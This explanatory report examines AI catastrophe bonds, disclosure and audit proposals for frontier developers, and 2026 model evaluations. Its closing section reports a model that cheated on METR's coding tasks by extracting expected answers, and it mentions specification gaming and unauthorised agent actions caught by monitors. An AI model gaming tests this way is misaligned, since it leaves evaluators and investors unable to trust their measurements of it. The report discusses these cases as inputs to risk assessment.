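# Mandatory Risk Disclosure by Frontier AI Developers as a Condition for Insurance-Linked Finance

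## Catastrophe bonds, insurance and the disclosure condition

A catastrophe bond is an investment whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. It is the best-known kind of insurance-linked security, a tradeable investment whose return depends on whether insured losses occur. Insurers and reinsurers (which insure insurers) use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to pension funds, hedge funds and other investors.

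Some recent proposals would let frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use the catastrophe bond market too. A developer would pay investors to carry part of the cost of an AI catastrophe. In exchange, it would disclose technical and operational risk metrics and submit to a third-party audit. Technical risk metrics describe a model or its safeguards, such as how often the model takes a forbidden action in a test. Operational risk metrics describe how the company runs its systems, such as how long it takes to detect and report an incident. In the audit, a body the developer does not control would examine its claims and practices. No developer appears to have sold such a bond yet, so most of the evidence on pricing comes from other risks.

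The catastrophe bond market grew out of Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. According to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018), the storm did $27 billion of damage and led to the failure of eight insurers. Reinsurance became scarce, and the first catastrophe bonds followed later in the decade. *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026) put the market above $66 billion in November 2026, after more than $20 billion of new issues that year.

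### How the money moves

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond is the party that wants protection. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only for this transaction and is insulated from any bankruptcy of the sponsor. The vehicle signs an insurance contract with the sponsor and sells bonds to investors, for example $100 million of bonds with a three-year term. The investors pay the full amount at the start, and a trust account holds it as collateral in safe assets such as US Treasury bills. The investors receive a regular coupon made up of the interest on the collateral and a premium from the sponsor.

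The contract also defines a trigger, the condition for a payout. If the trigger occurs during the term, the vehicle pays some or all of the collateral to the sponsor. Otherwise, the investors get their principal back at the end of the term. Braun and Kousky (2021), in *Catastrophe Bonds*, point out that the arrangement protects each side from the other's default because the money is already in the account when a disaster occurs.

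Now the price. Suppose that a modelling firm puts the expected loss at 2%, so that investors should expect to lose $2 million of principal in an average year. A 2% yearly chance of losing everything gives that figure, and so does a 4% chance of losing half. A premium of $2 million would only break even on average, so the sponsor has to offer more, say $8 million. The extra $6 million is the risk premium. Divided by the expected loss, it gives a risk multiple of 3. (Dividing the whole $8 million by the expected loss would give 4, so multiples from different publications need some care.)

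If the yearly chance of total loss is 2%, the bond has about a 94% chance of reaching the end of its three-year term intact. In that case, investors collect $24 million in premiums, plus interest. If a disaster occurs in the second year, they lose $100 million after collecting at most $16 million in premiums.

The calculation depends on the 2% expected loss. If the true figure is 4%, the risk premium falls to $4 million and the multiple to 1. At 8%, investors are paid nothing for carrying the risk. Nobody can observe the expected loss directly. Investors see a modelling firm's estimate of it, along with an offering circular, which sets out the bond's terms.

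Investors' losses on a real bond of the same size, Mariah Re, depended heavily on such a model. The bond, which the Chicago Fed describes in detail, protected the insurer American Family Mutual from November 2010 and paid a 6.25% coupon. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated total US insurance industry losses from thunderstorms and tornadoes, and American Family would receive a dollar for every dollar of that total above $825 million, up to $100 million. By the end of October 2011, after a terrible tornado season, AIR's estimate stood at $836.6 million, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. A month later, AIR reclassified the losses from one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". Because its method gave metropolitan losses more weight, the estimate rose to $954.6 million, and investors lost the full $100 million.

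Mariah Re had an industry-loss trigger. Braun and Kousky describe three others:

- An indemnity trigger follows the sponsor's own losses.
- A parametric trigger follows a physical measurement, such as wind speed or the magnitude of an earthquake.
- A modelled-loss trigger follows a third party's estimate of the sponsor's losses, and has almost disappeared.

Parametric triggers are the most transparent to investors, but they leave the sponsor with the most basis risk, the chance of suffering a loss that the bond does not pay for. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority accepted this trade-off when insurance became hard to find after Hurricane Sandy flooded its subway in 2012. It sponsored a $200 million bond triggered by the height of the water at selected tidal gauges. This measure was easy to understand and outside the authority's control, and an AI developer has no obvious equivalent.

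### Why insurers struggle with extreme AI losses

Insurance works best when an insurer can estimate the chance and size of a loss, when losses strike policyholders independently, and when the worst case has a limit. Extreme AI losses fit all three conditions poorly, and these are among the six criteria that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to judge which AI losses private insurers can cover.

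The record of past AI losses is short and quickly goes out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so a model built on last year's claims describes systems that few people still use. Risks can still be modelled when loss data are scarce. Braun and Kousky explain that historical data on the worst natural disasters are also too sparse for reliable estimates, so modelling firms add scientific models and data on insured buildings. Terrorism is a closer parallel to AI because it has no physics to model. Carpenter (2026) observes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants them to do the same for severe AI risks. To do so, insurers would need information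 about AI systems, much of which is held by the developers.

Correlation is harder to work around. Consider an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, about ten arrive each year, and more than twenty would be very unlikely. If all the policyholders depend on one AI model, and a flaw in that model is the only danger, the insurer may see no claims for decades and then a thousand at once. The average is the same in both cases, but the insurer must hold much more capital in the second. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, which puts the real market close to the second case. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that a review by the economist Martin Eling also places failures that hit many organisations together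 among the hardest AI risks to insure, along with losses for which responsibility is unclear.

The size of potential losses is another obstacle. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above. As a guide to what AI-enabled bioterrorism might cost, they put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. The world's reinsurers held a record $800 billion in capital, according to figures from the broker Aon reported in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026), and that money already backs every other kind of disaster. Policies written specifically for AI have much smaller limits, such as the $50 million that the reinsurer Munich Re offers.

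Catastrophe bonds partly address the size of potential losses by bringing in money from outside the insurance industry, but every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral. A reinsurer can promise more than it holds because its risks seldom cause losses at the same time. Discussing data centre insurance in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these deals, says traditional reinsurers can take on more risk because they use leverage. Braun and Kousky in effect argue that this advantage fades for the rarest and largest losses, where a reinsurer also has to set aside a dollar for each dollar at stake. That makes the bonds competitive for extreme risks, but a $66 billion market is still too small for a trillion-dollar loss, and the bonds do not supply the missing loss history.

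### Why the buyer of risk wants information

An investor in an AI catastrophe bond would know much less than the sponsor about the risk the bond covers. Economists call the problem this causes before the sale adverse selection, and the problem it causes afterwards moral hazard.

Adverse selection is the tendency of bad risks to seek cover while good risks stay away. For example, two developers might each want a $100 million bond. One has strong safeguards and a true expected loss of 1%, and the other has weak safeguards and a true expected loss of 5%. Investors who cannot tell them apart price both at the average, 3%. The careful developer knows it is overpaying and drops out, leaving investors with a 5% risk at a price meant for 3%. If investors see this coming, they charge for 5% from the start, and the careful developer never gets a fair offer. Investors could not solve this problem by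 looking at how capable each model is. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar capability and got very different results, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed.

A careful developer could set itself apart by volunteering its test results if investors can check them and releasing them does little harm. Investors would then take a rival's silence as a sign of poor results, and no disclosure rule would be needed. But a developer can report only its most flattering tests, and a detailed account of its safeguards may help competitors or attackers. An audit addresses the selective reporting but not the confidentiality problem.

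Moral hazard arises once cover is in place, because a party has less reason to prevent a loss when someone else will bear part of the cost. Braun and Kousky give the example of an insurer that sells a bond with an indemnity trigger and may then relax its standards for writing policies and checking claims. They argue that an industry-loss trigger removes this temptation because the sponsor can influence neither the industry's losses nor the calculation of the index.

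That solution works poorly for AI. An insurer's conduct may change its own losses but not the hurricane, whereas a frontier developer's conduct changes the probability of the catastrophe itself, whatever the trigger measures. There are also so few developers that one company's failure could account for most of an industry's total losses. Investors would therefore want information on incident counts, changes to safeguards and delays in testing throughout the bond's term, as well as on the day of sale. How much they would need it depends on the size of the bond. Specialist insurers quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* put the potential liabilities of the largest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $100 million bond would barely alter the incentives of a developer facing liabilities that large, so for early, small bonds adverse selection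 looks like a more serious worry than moral hazard.

### What could make disclosure mandatory

Investors can refuse to buy the bonds without disclosure. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that developers would need to publish risk metrics and accept audits for the bonds to be "investable". Refusal has worked before. Lehman Brothers guaranteed the collateral of some catastrophe bonds, and after it collapsed in September 2008, new issues stopped until January 2009, when sponsors had found safer arrangements for the collateral, according to the Chicago Fed. But investors evidently accept limited information when the price is right. Braun and Kousky report that indemnity triggers are by far the most widely used, even though investors have no direct access to data on the sponsor's insurance portfolio. Investors' leverage is also limited because a developer that dislikes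 the terms can go without a bond.

A law could require developers to hold cover as a condition of operating. AI Frontiers also suggests this, using the liability requirements for nuclear plants as its model. Developers would then need insurance-linked market access, the practical ability to raise money from these investors, to stay in business. The law would not need to mention disclosure, because developers would have to meet investors' demands for it to get cover. It would also give a small group of investors a veto over a developer's licence, and if none of them would sell cover at any price, the requirement would amount to a ban.

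Securities law works differently, because the duty to disclose comes from selling securities, whether or not insurance is involved. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe its material risks. Anthropic warns in its registration statement, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nobody could calculate an expected loss from that warning. Selling a catastrophe bond would not necessarily require even this much disclosure. The $20 billion that Evans counts consists of private deals and of bonds sold under Rule 144A, a US rule that allows large institutions to trade unregistered securities among themselves.

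### Who receives the information

AI Frontiers calls for public disclosure. Academics, journalists and rival modelling firms could then test a developer's figures and publish their own. Competitors and attackers would also have access to the disclosed information.

The people who set the price are a far smaller group. Specialist fund managers held almost three-quarters of the catastrophe bond market in 2020, according to Braun and Kousky. Morningstar's *Catastrophe Bond Fund Guide* listed 43 dedicated investment vehicles in June 2026, and the ten largest held three-quarters of the assets. A developer could open its records to these qualified investors, and to insurers, under confidentiality agreements. Investors with most of the market's buying power would then have the data, but outsiders could not catch a mistake that the investors and insurers shared.

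The narrowest form of disclosure is to an auditor or a regulator, who examines the raw material and releases a score, an opinion or nothing. Trout and colleagues note that much of the incident data developers must report under the European Union's AI Act will reach only the authorities, so it will not help anyone set a price. They suggest that governments could share summary scores from classified tests of frontier models with insurers. They also doubt that bonds could replace standards, underwriting and audits, because a bond's price can reflect only information that somebody has already paid to gather. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless of that interest.

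What would a developer have to disclose for an outsider to estimate the risk? Would investors use that information to make their own estimates of what the risk is worth, or would they all adopt one auditor's score or one firm's model, as the holders of Mariah Re had to accept AIR's calculations? How much would disclosure to each audience compromise the developer's trade secrets and security?

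## Two proposals for bonds that cover AI catastrophes

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil wrote the AI Frontiers article that proposes making public disclosure a condition of AI catastrophe bonds. Weil is a law professor who studies how liability could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Reti runs Exona Lab, which his AI Frontiers biography describes as a startup focused on AI risk quantification. Buyers and sellers of these bonds would need a lot of that work, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal.

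Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) make a more formal case in *AI Risk Bonds*, with a model of how disclosure would lower the yield that investors demand. They expect investors to rely on auditors' ratings, whereas Reti and Weil want investors to study the developers' figures and form their own views.

### An index that moves the coupon

In Reti and Weil's design, the developer pays investors a coupon made up of a base rate and a floating surcharge. The surcharge depends on the developer's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent assessment of its safety practices and operational controls. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating, which affects what a company pays to borrow. A developer with a better score would pay less for the same cover, and improving its score during the bond's term would lower its payments.

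Nobody has built the index yet. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could assemble it from work that other organisations already do. METR, Apollo Research and a UK government institute test models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on methods for auditing frontier developers. Reti and Weil do not specify how much weight a failed safety test should carry relative to, say, a slow incident report, or how large the surcharge should be.

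Reti and Weil argue that the public metrics and audits, besides feeding the index, would let capital markets "form independent price views rather than relying on guesswork".

A developer also needs a reason to buy the cover. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on frontier models that insurance probably would not work without liability. A company that does not expect to pay for a catastrophe gains little from insurance or a bond that covers one. Reti and Weil accept that developers are not automatically liable for all the harm their systems cause. But they suggest developers might want protection anyway, citing lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025 alleging that chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. If developers still did not want the bonds, a regulator could make them a condition of a licence.

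### What the premiums would buy

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6. Their formula for the coupon is the expected loss plus the expected loss times the multiple:

- With a multiple of 4, the coupon is 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%.
- With a multiple of 6, the coupon is 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%.

They then assume that five developers each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. Dividing that total by 14% gives $357 million of cover, and dividing it by 10% gives $500 million, which is consistent with their published range of $350 million to $500 million.

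The formula divides only the risk premium by the expected loss, whereas catastrophe bond traders usually divide the whole spread (the coupon minus the interest on the collateral). Reti and Weil, citing the trade publication Artemis, say that past bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. Those figures probably follow the traders' definition, because the accompanying AI Frontiers chart plots the expected loss and the spread. With that definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 gives a spread of only 8 to 12%, and $50 million a year buys $417 million to $625 million of cover. Reti and Weil's spread of 10 to 14% would be 5 to 7 times the expected loss, which is mostly above the range they cite for past bonds. The slip makes their estimate of the cover more cautious, and a high price is plausible anyway for a new and poorly understood risk.

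The 2% is much less reliable than the multiple. Reti and Weil offer it as their own estimate and call the true probability highly uncertain. Extending the US Treasury's terrorism exercise to AI, as Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose, would improve the estimate only a little. In one terrorism scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. But a disaster that caused $5 billion in losses would wipe out a $500 million bond just as completely. The expected loss on a small bond therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is, and the Treasury does not ask insurers to estimate that likelihood in its exercise.

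Reti and Weil's figures also roughly indicate what disclosure would be worth to a developer. On a $100 million bond with an expected loss of 2%, moving from a multiple of 6 to a multiple of 4 saves $4 million a year. If the disclosures persuaded investors that the expected loss was 1% instead of 2%, the coupon at a multiple of 5 would fall from 12% to 6%, saving $6 million a year. Reti and Weil say that frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A developer that regards its test methods or safeguards as valuable secrets is unlikely to publish them to save $6 million a year. For a bond of this size, a licence condition would have to provide most of the incentive to disclose.

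They expect mandates and growing confidence to expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion. If coupons stayed the same, the five developers would pay premiums of about $500 million a year in total, or $100 million each. The savings from a good record would grow in proportion and might become large enough to matter.

It is also unclear whether the five developers would share one pool of money. The calculation adds their premiums together and divides the total by a single coupon, which suggests they would. In that case, one developer's catastrophe could use up the whole $500 million and leave the other four without cover. Separate bonds would avoid this and suit an index that scores each company, but each developer would have only $71 million to $100 million of protection.

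### Choosing a trigger

A bond's trigger determines what investors are betting on, and therefore what they need to know. Reti and Weil consider triggers based on court decisions, measurable events and industry-wide losses.

A court award of damages is accurate but slow. A three-year bond could mature years before a final judgment, so the contract would have to keep holding investors' money until the litigation ended. If the developer settled out of court, there might be no judgment to release the money. Investors would need to understand liability law as well as AI.

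A parametric trigger pays faster. Reti and Weil's example is an AI system that autonomously gains access to resources above a set threshold. A reader commenting on the article asked how anyone would apply this if the money sat in a fund under the name of a person acting for the AI. The New York subway bond used tidal gauges that the sponsor did not control, but the record of an AI system's actions is likely to be in the logs of the developer, which is the sponsor. An auditor would have to check that the logs were complete, both before the sale and during the bond's term.

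Leung and colleagues argue that AI catastrophe bonds don't exist because there is no accepted parametric trigger. Their candidate triggers include a provider's outage, the suspension of a model and a rollback to an earlier version. They warn that such events may not match insured losses closely, which would leave the sponsor with high basis risk. They expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth of six ways to handle the failure of a widely used model to arrive, followed by a government backstop.

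Leung and colleagues had in mind protection for businesses that use AI and for their insurers, who cannot control an outage or a rollback. Because a developer can, a bond that paid it $100 million after a rollback would let it trigger its own payout, and investors would be right not to buy that bond.

An industry-wide trigger would remove the need to prove which developer was at fault, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. Reti and Weil acknowledge that it would also weaken safety incentives, because developers would share the cost of one another's failures. They expect the index to correct some of this, since a careless developer would still pay a higher surcharge.

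They think the most practical early design might combine two triggers. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. This would protect investors against false alarms, but victims would wait as long as with a court trigger alone. Another reader objects that the worst AI catastrophes would leave no courts, measurements or industry. That objection applies to any insurance contract, and it means the bonds can only cover disasters that the legal and financial systems survive.

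### Would investors form their own view of the price?

Using an index to set the coupon is in tension with letting a market set the price. Suppose the index sets the coupon on a one-year bond with $100 of principal at 12% plus the interest on the collateral. Two investors each want an expected return of 10% plus that interest.

One investor puts the chance of losing everything at 2%. On average she expects $98 of principal and $12 of coupon, or $110 in total, so she will pay the full $100. The other puts the chance at 6%, so he expects $106 and will pay only about $96. He cannot ask for a higher coupon because the index has already set it. He can act on his estimate only by bidding less when the bond goes on sale, trading on it later, or not buying.

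A price of $96 would be useful information, but it would also cancel out the index's effect. The trust account still needs $100, so the developer would have to add the missing $4. Including the coupon, its protection would cost nearly $16, roughly what the sceptical investor would have asked for without an index. On the day of the sale, the index therefore affects the developer's costs only to the extent that investors believe it. Its effect is stronger after the sale, because a change in the score changes the payments without anyone having to agree to a new price. Investors who disagreed could only sell, and a small, specially written bond might find few buyers.

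Reti and Weil say that if the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors did not understand the trigger or already had too much money in AI. Reti and Weil note that a triggering event would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, whereas hurricanes have little effect on stock markets. They suggest that investors could hold the bond while betting against technology shares, but investors would add the cost of this hedge to the yield they demand. A high yield would then reflect both the chance of a catastrophe and the risk of losing money on AI shares at the same time, and the two would be hard to separate.

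Analysts could still ignore the index and price the bonds themselves, because Reti and Weil want developers to publish the underlying metrics as well as the score. But it would be hard to convert those metrics into a probability.

A hypothetical developer discloses three audited figures. Its agents carry out a billion tasks a year, they attempt a forbidden action once in every 100,000 tasks, and its monitoring stops 99.9% of those attempts. About ten attempts a year get through. If one in 500 of these causes a loss big enough to trigger the bond, the yearly chance of a trigger is about 2%. If one in 50 does, the chance is about 18%, and a 12% coupon is far too low. Investors who accept all three figures could still differ by a factor of nine in their estimates, because nobody has observed enough catastrophes to know how often an attempt that gets through causes such a loss.

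An analyst who has thought hard about that step might have a view worth trading on, but many investors would probably look for something simpler. An article in Lawfare predicts that liability insurers will base AI premiums on crude measures such as a company's size and sector, partly because the safety of an individual company's systems is hard to assess. Bond investors would face the same difficulty and might well use the Catastrophic Risk Index as their crude measure. The bond's price would then reflect the assessment already in the index.

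### How slowly experience would correct a mistake

Investors can tolerate a poor first estimate if they can soon correct it using actual losses, but catastrophic losses are too rare for that. If five developers each face the same yearly chance of a triggering loss, independently of one another, the chance that none of them has one in ten years is a single developer's yearly chance of avoiding one, raised to the power of 50 (five developers times ten years).

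| True yearly risk for each developer | Chance of no loss in three years | Chance of no loss in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 61% |
| 2% | 74% | 36% |
| 5% | 46% | 8% |

Ten years without a loss at any of five developers would be fairly strong evidence against an annual risk of 5% per developer. It would do little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, although the fair price at 2% is twice as high. An investor who initially considered all three rates equally likely would lower their average estimate from 2.7% to 1.6% over the decade. A typical bond lasts three years, and the chance of no loss in that time would be almost 50% if the true risk were 5%. If the true risk were 2%, it would take about 30 years for the chance of no loss to fall below 5%.

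These figures are optimistic because frontier developers use similar methods and may share suppliers, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. If a single cause would make all five fail at once, ten years would give only ten observations, and the chance of seeing no failures in that decade at a 5% yearly risk would rise from 8% to 60%. The developers will also have replaced their models many times by then.

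Reti and Weil expect confidence in the bonds to come mainly from incidents that test the triggers or, if there are none, from audits and oversight. The table supports relying on audits and oversight, and disclosing operational metrics in particular. Near misses and safeguard failures happen far more often than catastrophes, so investors could see within a year or two whether they were becoming more common. Investors would have to assume that a developer with fewer near misses is also less likely to have a catastrophe, which is reasonable, but a record without catastrophic losses is too little evidence to confirm it.

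### AI risk bonds and the auditors who rate them

Papyshev and colleagues propose a bond for smaller disasters. They set aside the debate about human extinction and focus on "rogue" behaviour by current systems, which they define as a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or seriously misleading results. Examples include specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, and repeatedly giving confident, wrong answers where accuracy matters. If the bond's trigger occurs, the investors' money compensates the victims.

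The developer would write the trigger. Papyshev and colleagues argue that regulators could not list every dangerous behaviour in advance, since even developers cannot foresee them all, and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Writing a trigger would force each developer to explain what it thinks could go wrong. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher yield or refuse to buy if the trigger is too lenient, narrow or vague.

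Accredited auditors would assess the system, the trigger and the developer's risk management, and turn their findings into a standard rating. Because the developer would pay the auditors, they would have a conflict of interest. Papyshev and colleagues propose safeguards against this, such as having a neutral party assign the auditors. Investors could compare the yields of bonds with different ratings, much as buyers of corporate bonds do, without technical knowledge of AI safety.

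Their model describes the overall impact of an AI system as a random number, positive if the system does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. The number follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. Four quantities matter:

- μ is the impact that investors expect on average.
- s is the spread of outcomes that they think possible.
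- τ is the trigger, a negative number. If the impact is τ or worse, investors lose all their principal.
- p is the probability of that loss, which equals 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

An investor chooses between the bond and a safe asset that returns r for every dollar invested. The bond returns R if the trigger does not occur and nothing if it does. The investor dislikes risk, and a number *a* measures how much. Investors move money between the two assets until both are equally attractive, which happens when

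R − r = (1/*a*) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p × e^(*a*r))].

In this model, the yield falls when μ rises, because a safer system is less likely to reach the trigger. It also falls when s shrinks, provided that the trigger lies below the average outcome, as it would for any system worth releasing. Papyshev and colleagues base their case for disclosure on this second result. The more investors learn about a system, the narrower the range of outcomes they consider possible, and the less likely they think a disaster is.

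The example below uses invented numbers, with impact in billions of dollars, a safe return of 4% and *a* equal to 1.

| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of total loss | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 2 | 3 | −10 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Disclosure narrows the spread | 2 | 2.4 | −10 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Disclosure narrows the spread and lowers the average | −1 | 2.4 | −10 | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| No disclosure, but a more remote trigger | 2 | 3 | −13 | 0.7% | 5.2% |

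In the second row, disclosure reduces the perceived chance of a total loss by almost two-thirds and the spread by a fifth, which saves the developer about $2.2 million a year on a $100 million bond.

Disclosure can matter even more when investors are very cautious, because it can determine whether the bond sells at all. If *a* is 4 instead of 1, investors won't buy the bond at any yield if the chance of loss is 1.8%. At 0.7% they will buy it, but they demand almost 14 percentage points more than the safe return.

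### What the result depends on

The saving in the second row requires μ to stay the same. A developer's test results might show that its system is more dangerous than investors had thought, as in the third row, where the yield is higher than before disclosure. With these numbers, the developer loses by disclosing if the expected impact drops by more than $2.4 billion. Disclosure can also widen the spread, for example when an audit finds failures nobody had considered. Society may benefit most from disclosure when the news is bad, which is also when the developer has the strongest reason to withhold it, so the model supports mandatory disclosure more than voluntary disclosure.

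Papyshev and colleagues also assume that disclosures are truthful. Their proposal uses auditors to catch false ones, but their model includes no developers who lie or auditors who make mistakes. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory government programme that would charge developers fees according to their risk, estimated by surveying experts and the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which people give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Under the method's assumptions, an honest answer earns the best expected score. A catastrophe bond gives the developer no such reward for honesty, because the developer pays less when its disclosures make the risk look smaller, whether or not they are accurate.

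The model also simplifies by using one number, s, to control both ordinary outcomes and disasters. In practice, a developer could publish a great deal about how its system performs on everyday tasks but little about how it behaves in rare and dangerous situations. Investors would then become more certain about the middle of the distribution without learning anything about the tail, yet in the model their estimate of catastrophe risk would still fall.

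A developer could also lower its yield by narrowing the trigger. In the last row of the table, the developer discloses nothing and moves the trigger from a $10 billion harm to a $13 billion harm, and its yield drops by exactly as much as it did with disclosure. Papyshev and colleagues say that investors would penalise a trigger that is too narrow, but their own model implies the reverse, because investors are safer when the bond seldom pays out. Investors might still charge more for a vague trigger, since they could not tell when it would apply, but a narrow trigger hurts the potential victims, who do not set the price. A regulator that required the bonds would therefore have to set a minimum standard for triggers, which brings back some of the central rule-making that the proposal tries to avoid.

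Finally, the model has a single representative investor with no private information. Real markets can reveal new information when many people trade on different pieces of knowledge. In this model, the investor starts with beliefs about μ and s, and the formula converts them into a yield. If those beliefs come from an auditor's rating, the price is based on that rating too. The price would give the developer a reason to improve its rating, but it would not be an independent check on the auditor.

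The auditors might not be able to supply those beliefs either. Papyshev and colleagues say that auditors certify that a developer follows the best available practices and do not make predictions, but they later have the auditor evaluate μ and s, which are predictions about the system's impact. A certificate of good practice may well be evidence that a system is safer than others, but an investor can't determine from it whether the chance of a total loss is 1.8% or 0.7%.

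### Can bonds replace underwriting?

Trout and colleagues cite Reti and Weil's article when they argue that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. They point to the cost of assessing the risk, the complexity of the product, and how much more developers know than investors. They also expect bonds to supply only a small part of the cover, because full collateral makes them expensive. They say catastrophe bonds make up about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. They place more hope in a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own together, with the government covering the largest losses. Weil is one of the many co-authors of Trout's report, though a note in it says that co-authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

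Reti and Weil's best reply is that their bonds already require third-party audits, and that the Catastrophic Risk Index can't work without standards and testing. The bonds would add a financial reward for doing well. A developer can ignore a bad audit more easily if it costs nothing, and investors with their own money at stake have a reason to ask for better evidence. Trout and colleagues make much the same point about insurers, who bear the losses when their assessments are wrong, while firms that sell AI assurance services usually do not.

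This answers the objection that bonds would replace underwriting, but it leaves open who would pay for it. Investors holding a few million dollars each would have little reason to investigate a frontier developer themselves, since every other investor would benefit from the work. They would probably share one auditor or modelling firm, and the bonds' price would be only as independent as that firm. At least for the first bonds, investors would know mostly what an auditor had been able to confirm.

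## Tests and incidents of 2026: what an auditor can confirm

Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would probably want eight kinds of measurement. The technical ones are a model's dangerous capabilities, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and how often it takes actions that nobody authorised. The operational ones are incidents and near misses, the time taken to detect and report them, the security of the model's weights, monitoring coverage, and internal use of unreleased models. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

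The table lists who produces each metric today. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

| Metric | Who produces it now | Can an outsider reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Developers, AISI, METR, private testing firms | Partly. Many tests need a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply |
| Resistance of safeguards to misuse | Developers, government institutes | Yes for released products, but results depend on the testers' skill |
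| Rate of unauthorised action | Developers, AISI | Partly in simulations. Rates in real use come from the developer's logs |
| Incidents and near misses | Developers, plus victims and the press | Public incidents only |
| Time to detect and report | Developers, occasionally with outside reviewers | Rarely, because the detection date is in internal records |
| Security of model weights | Developers | No |
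| Monitoring coverage | Developers | No |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Developers | No |

### Dangerous capabilities

In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

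A model with a true success rate of only 78% would still succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in twenty. The test conditions leave much more room for doubt than the small sample does. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and an investor would need an estimate of how reliably it could.

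The choice of test also affects how capable a model appears. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports big improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on the "elite" ones. Someone who saw only the Zero Energy result might think the model had reached the top of the scale.

OpenAI also tests its own models, and it can disclose a finding quickly. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI later determined that the model did meet its critical threshold. This was useful news for an investor, but it was a yes or no answer based on a threshold that OpenAI had set itself.

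METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting a task's expected answer instead of working it out, so the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

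| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

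METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. If a Catastrophic Risk Index used time horizons without fixing the scoring rule in advance, a developer could honestly report either 11 hours or 270 hours for the same model.

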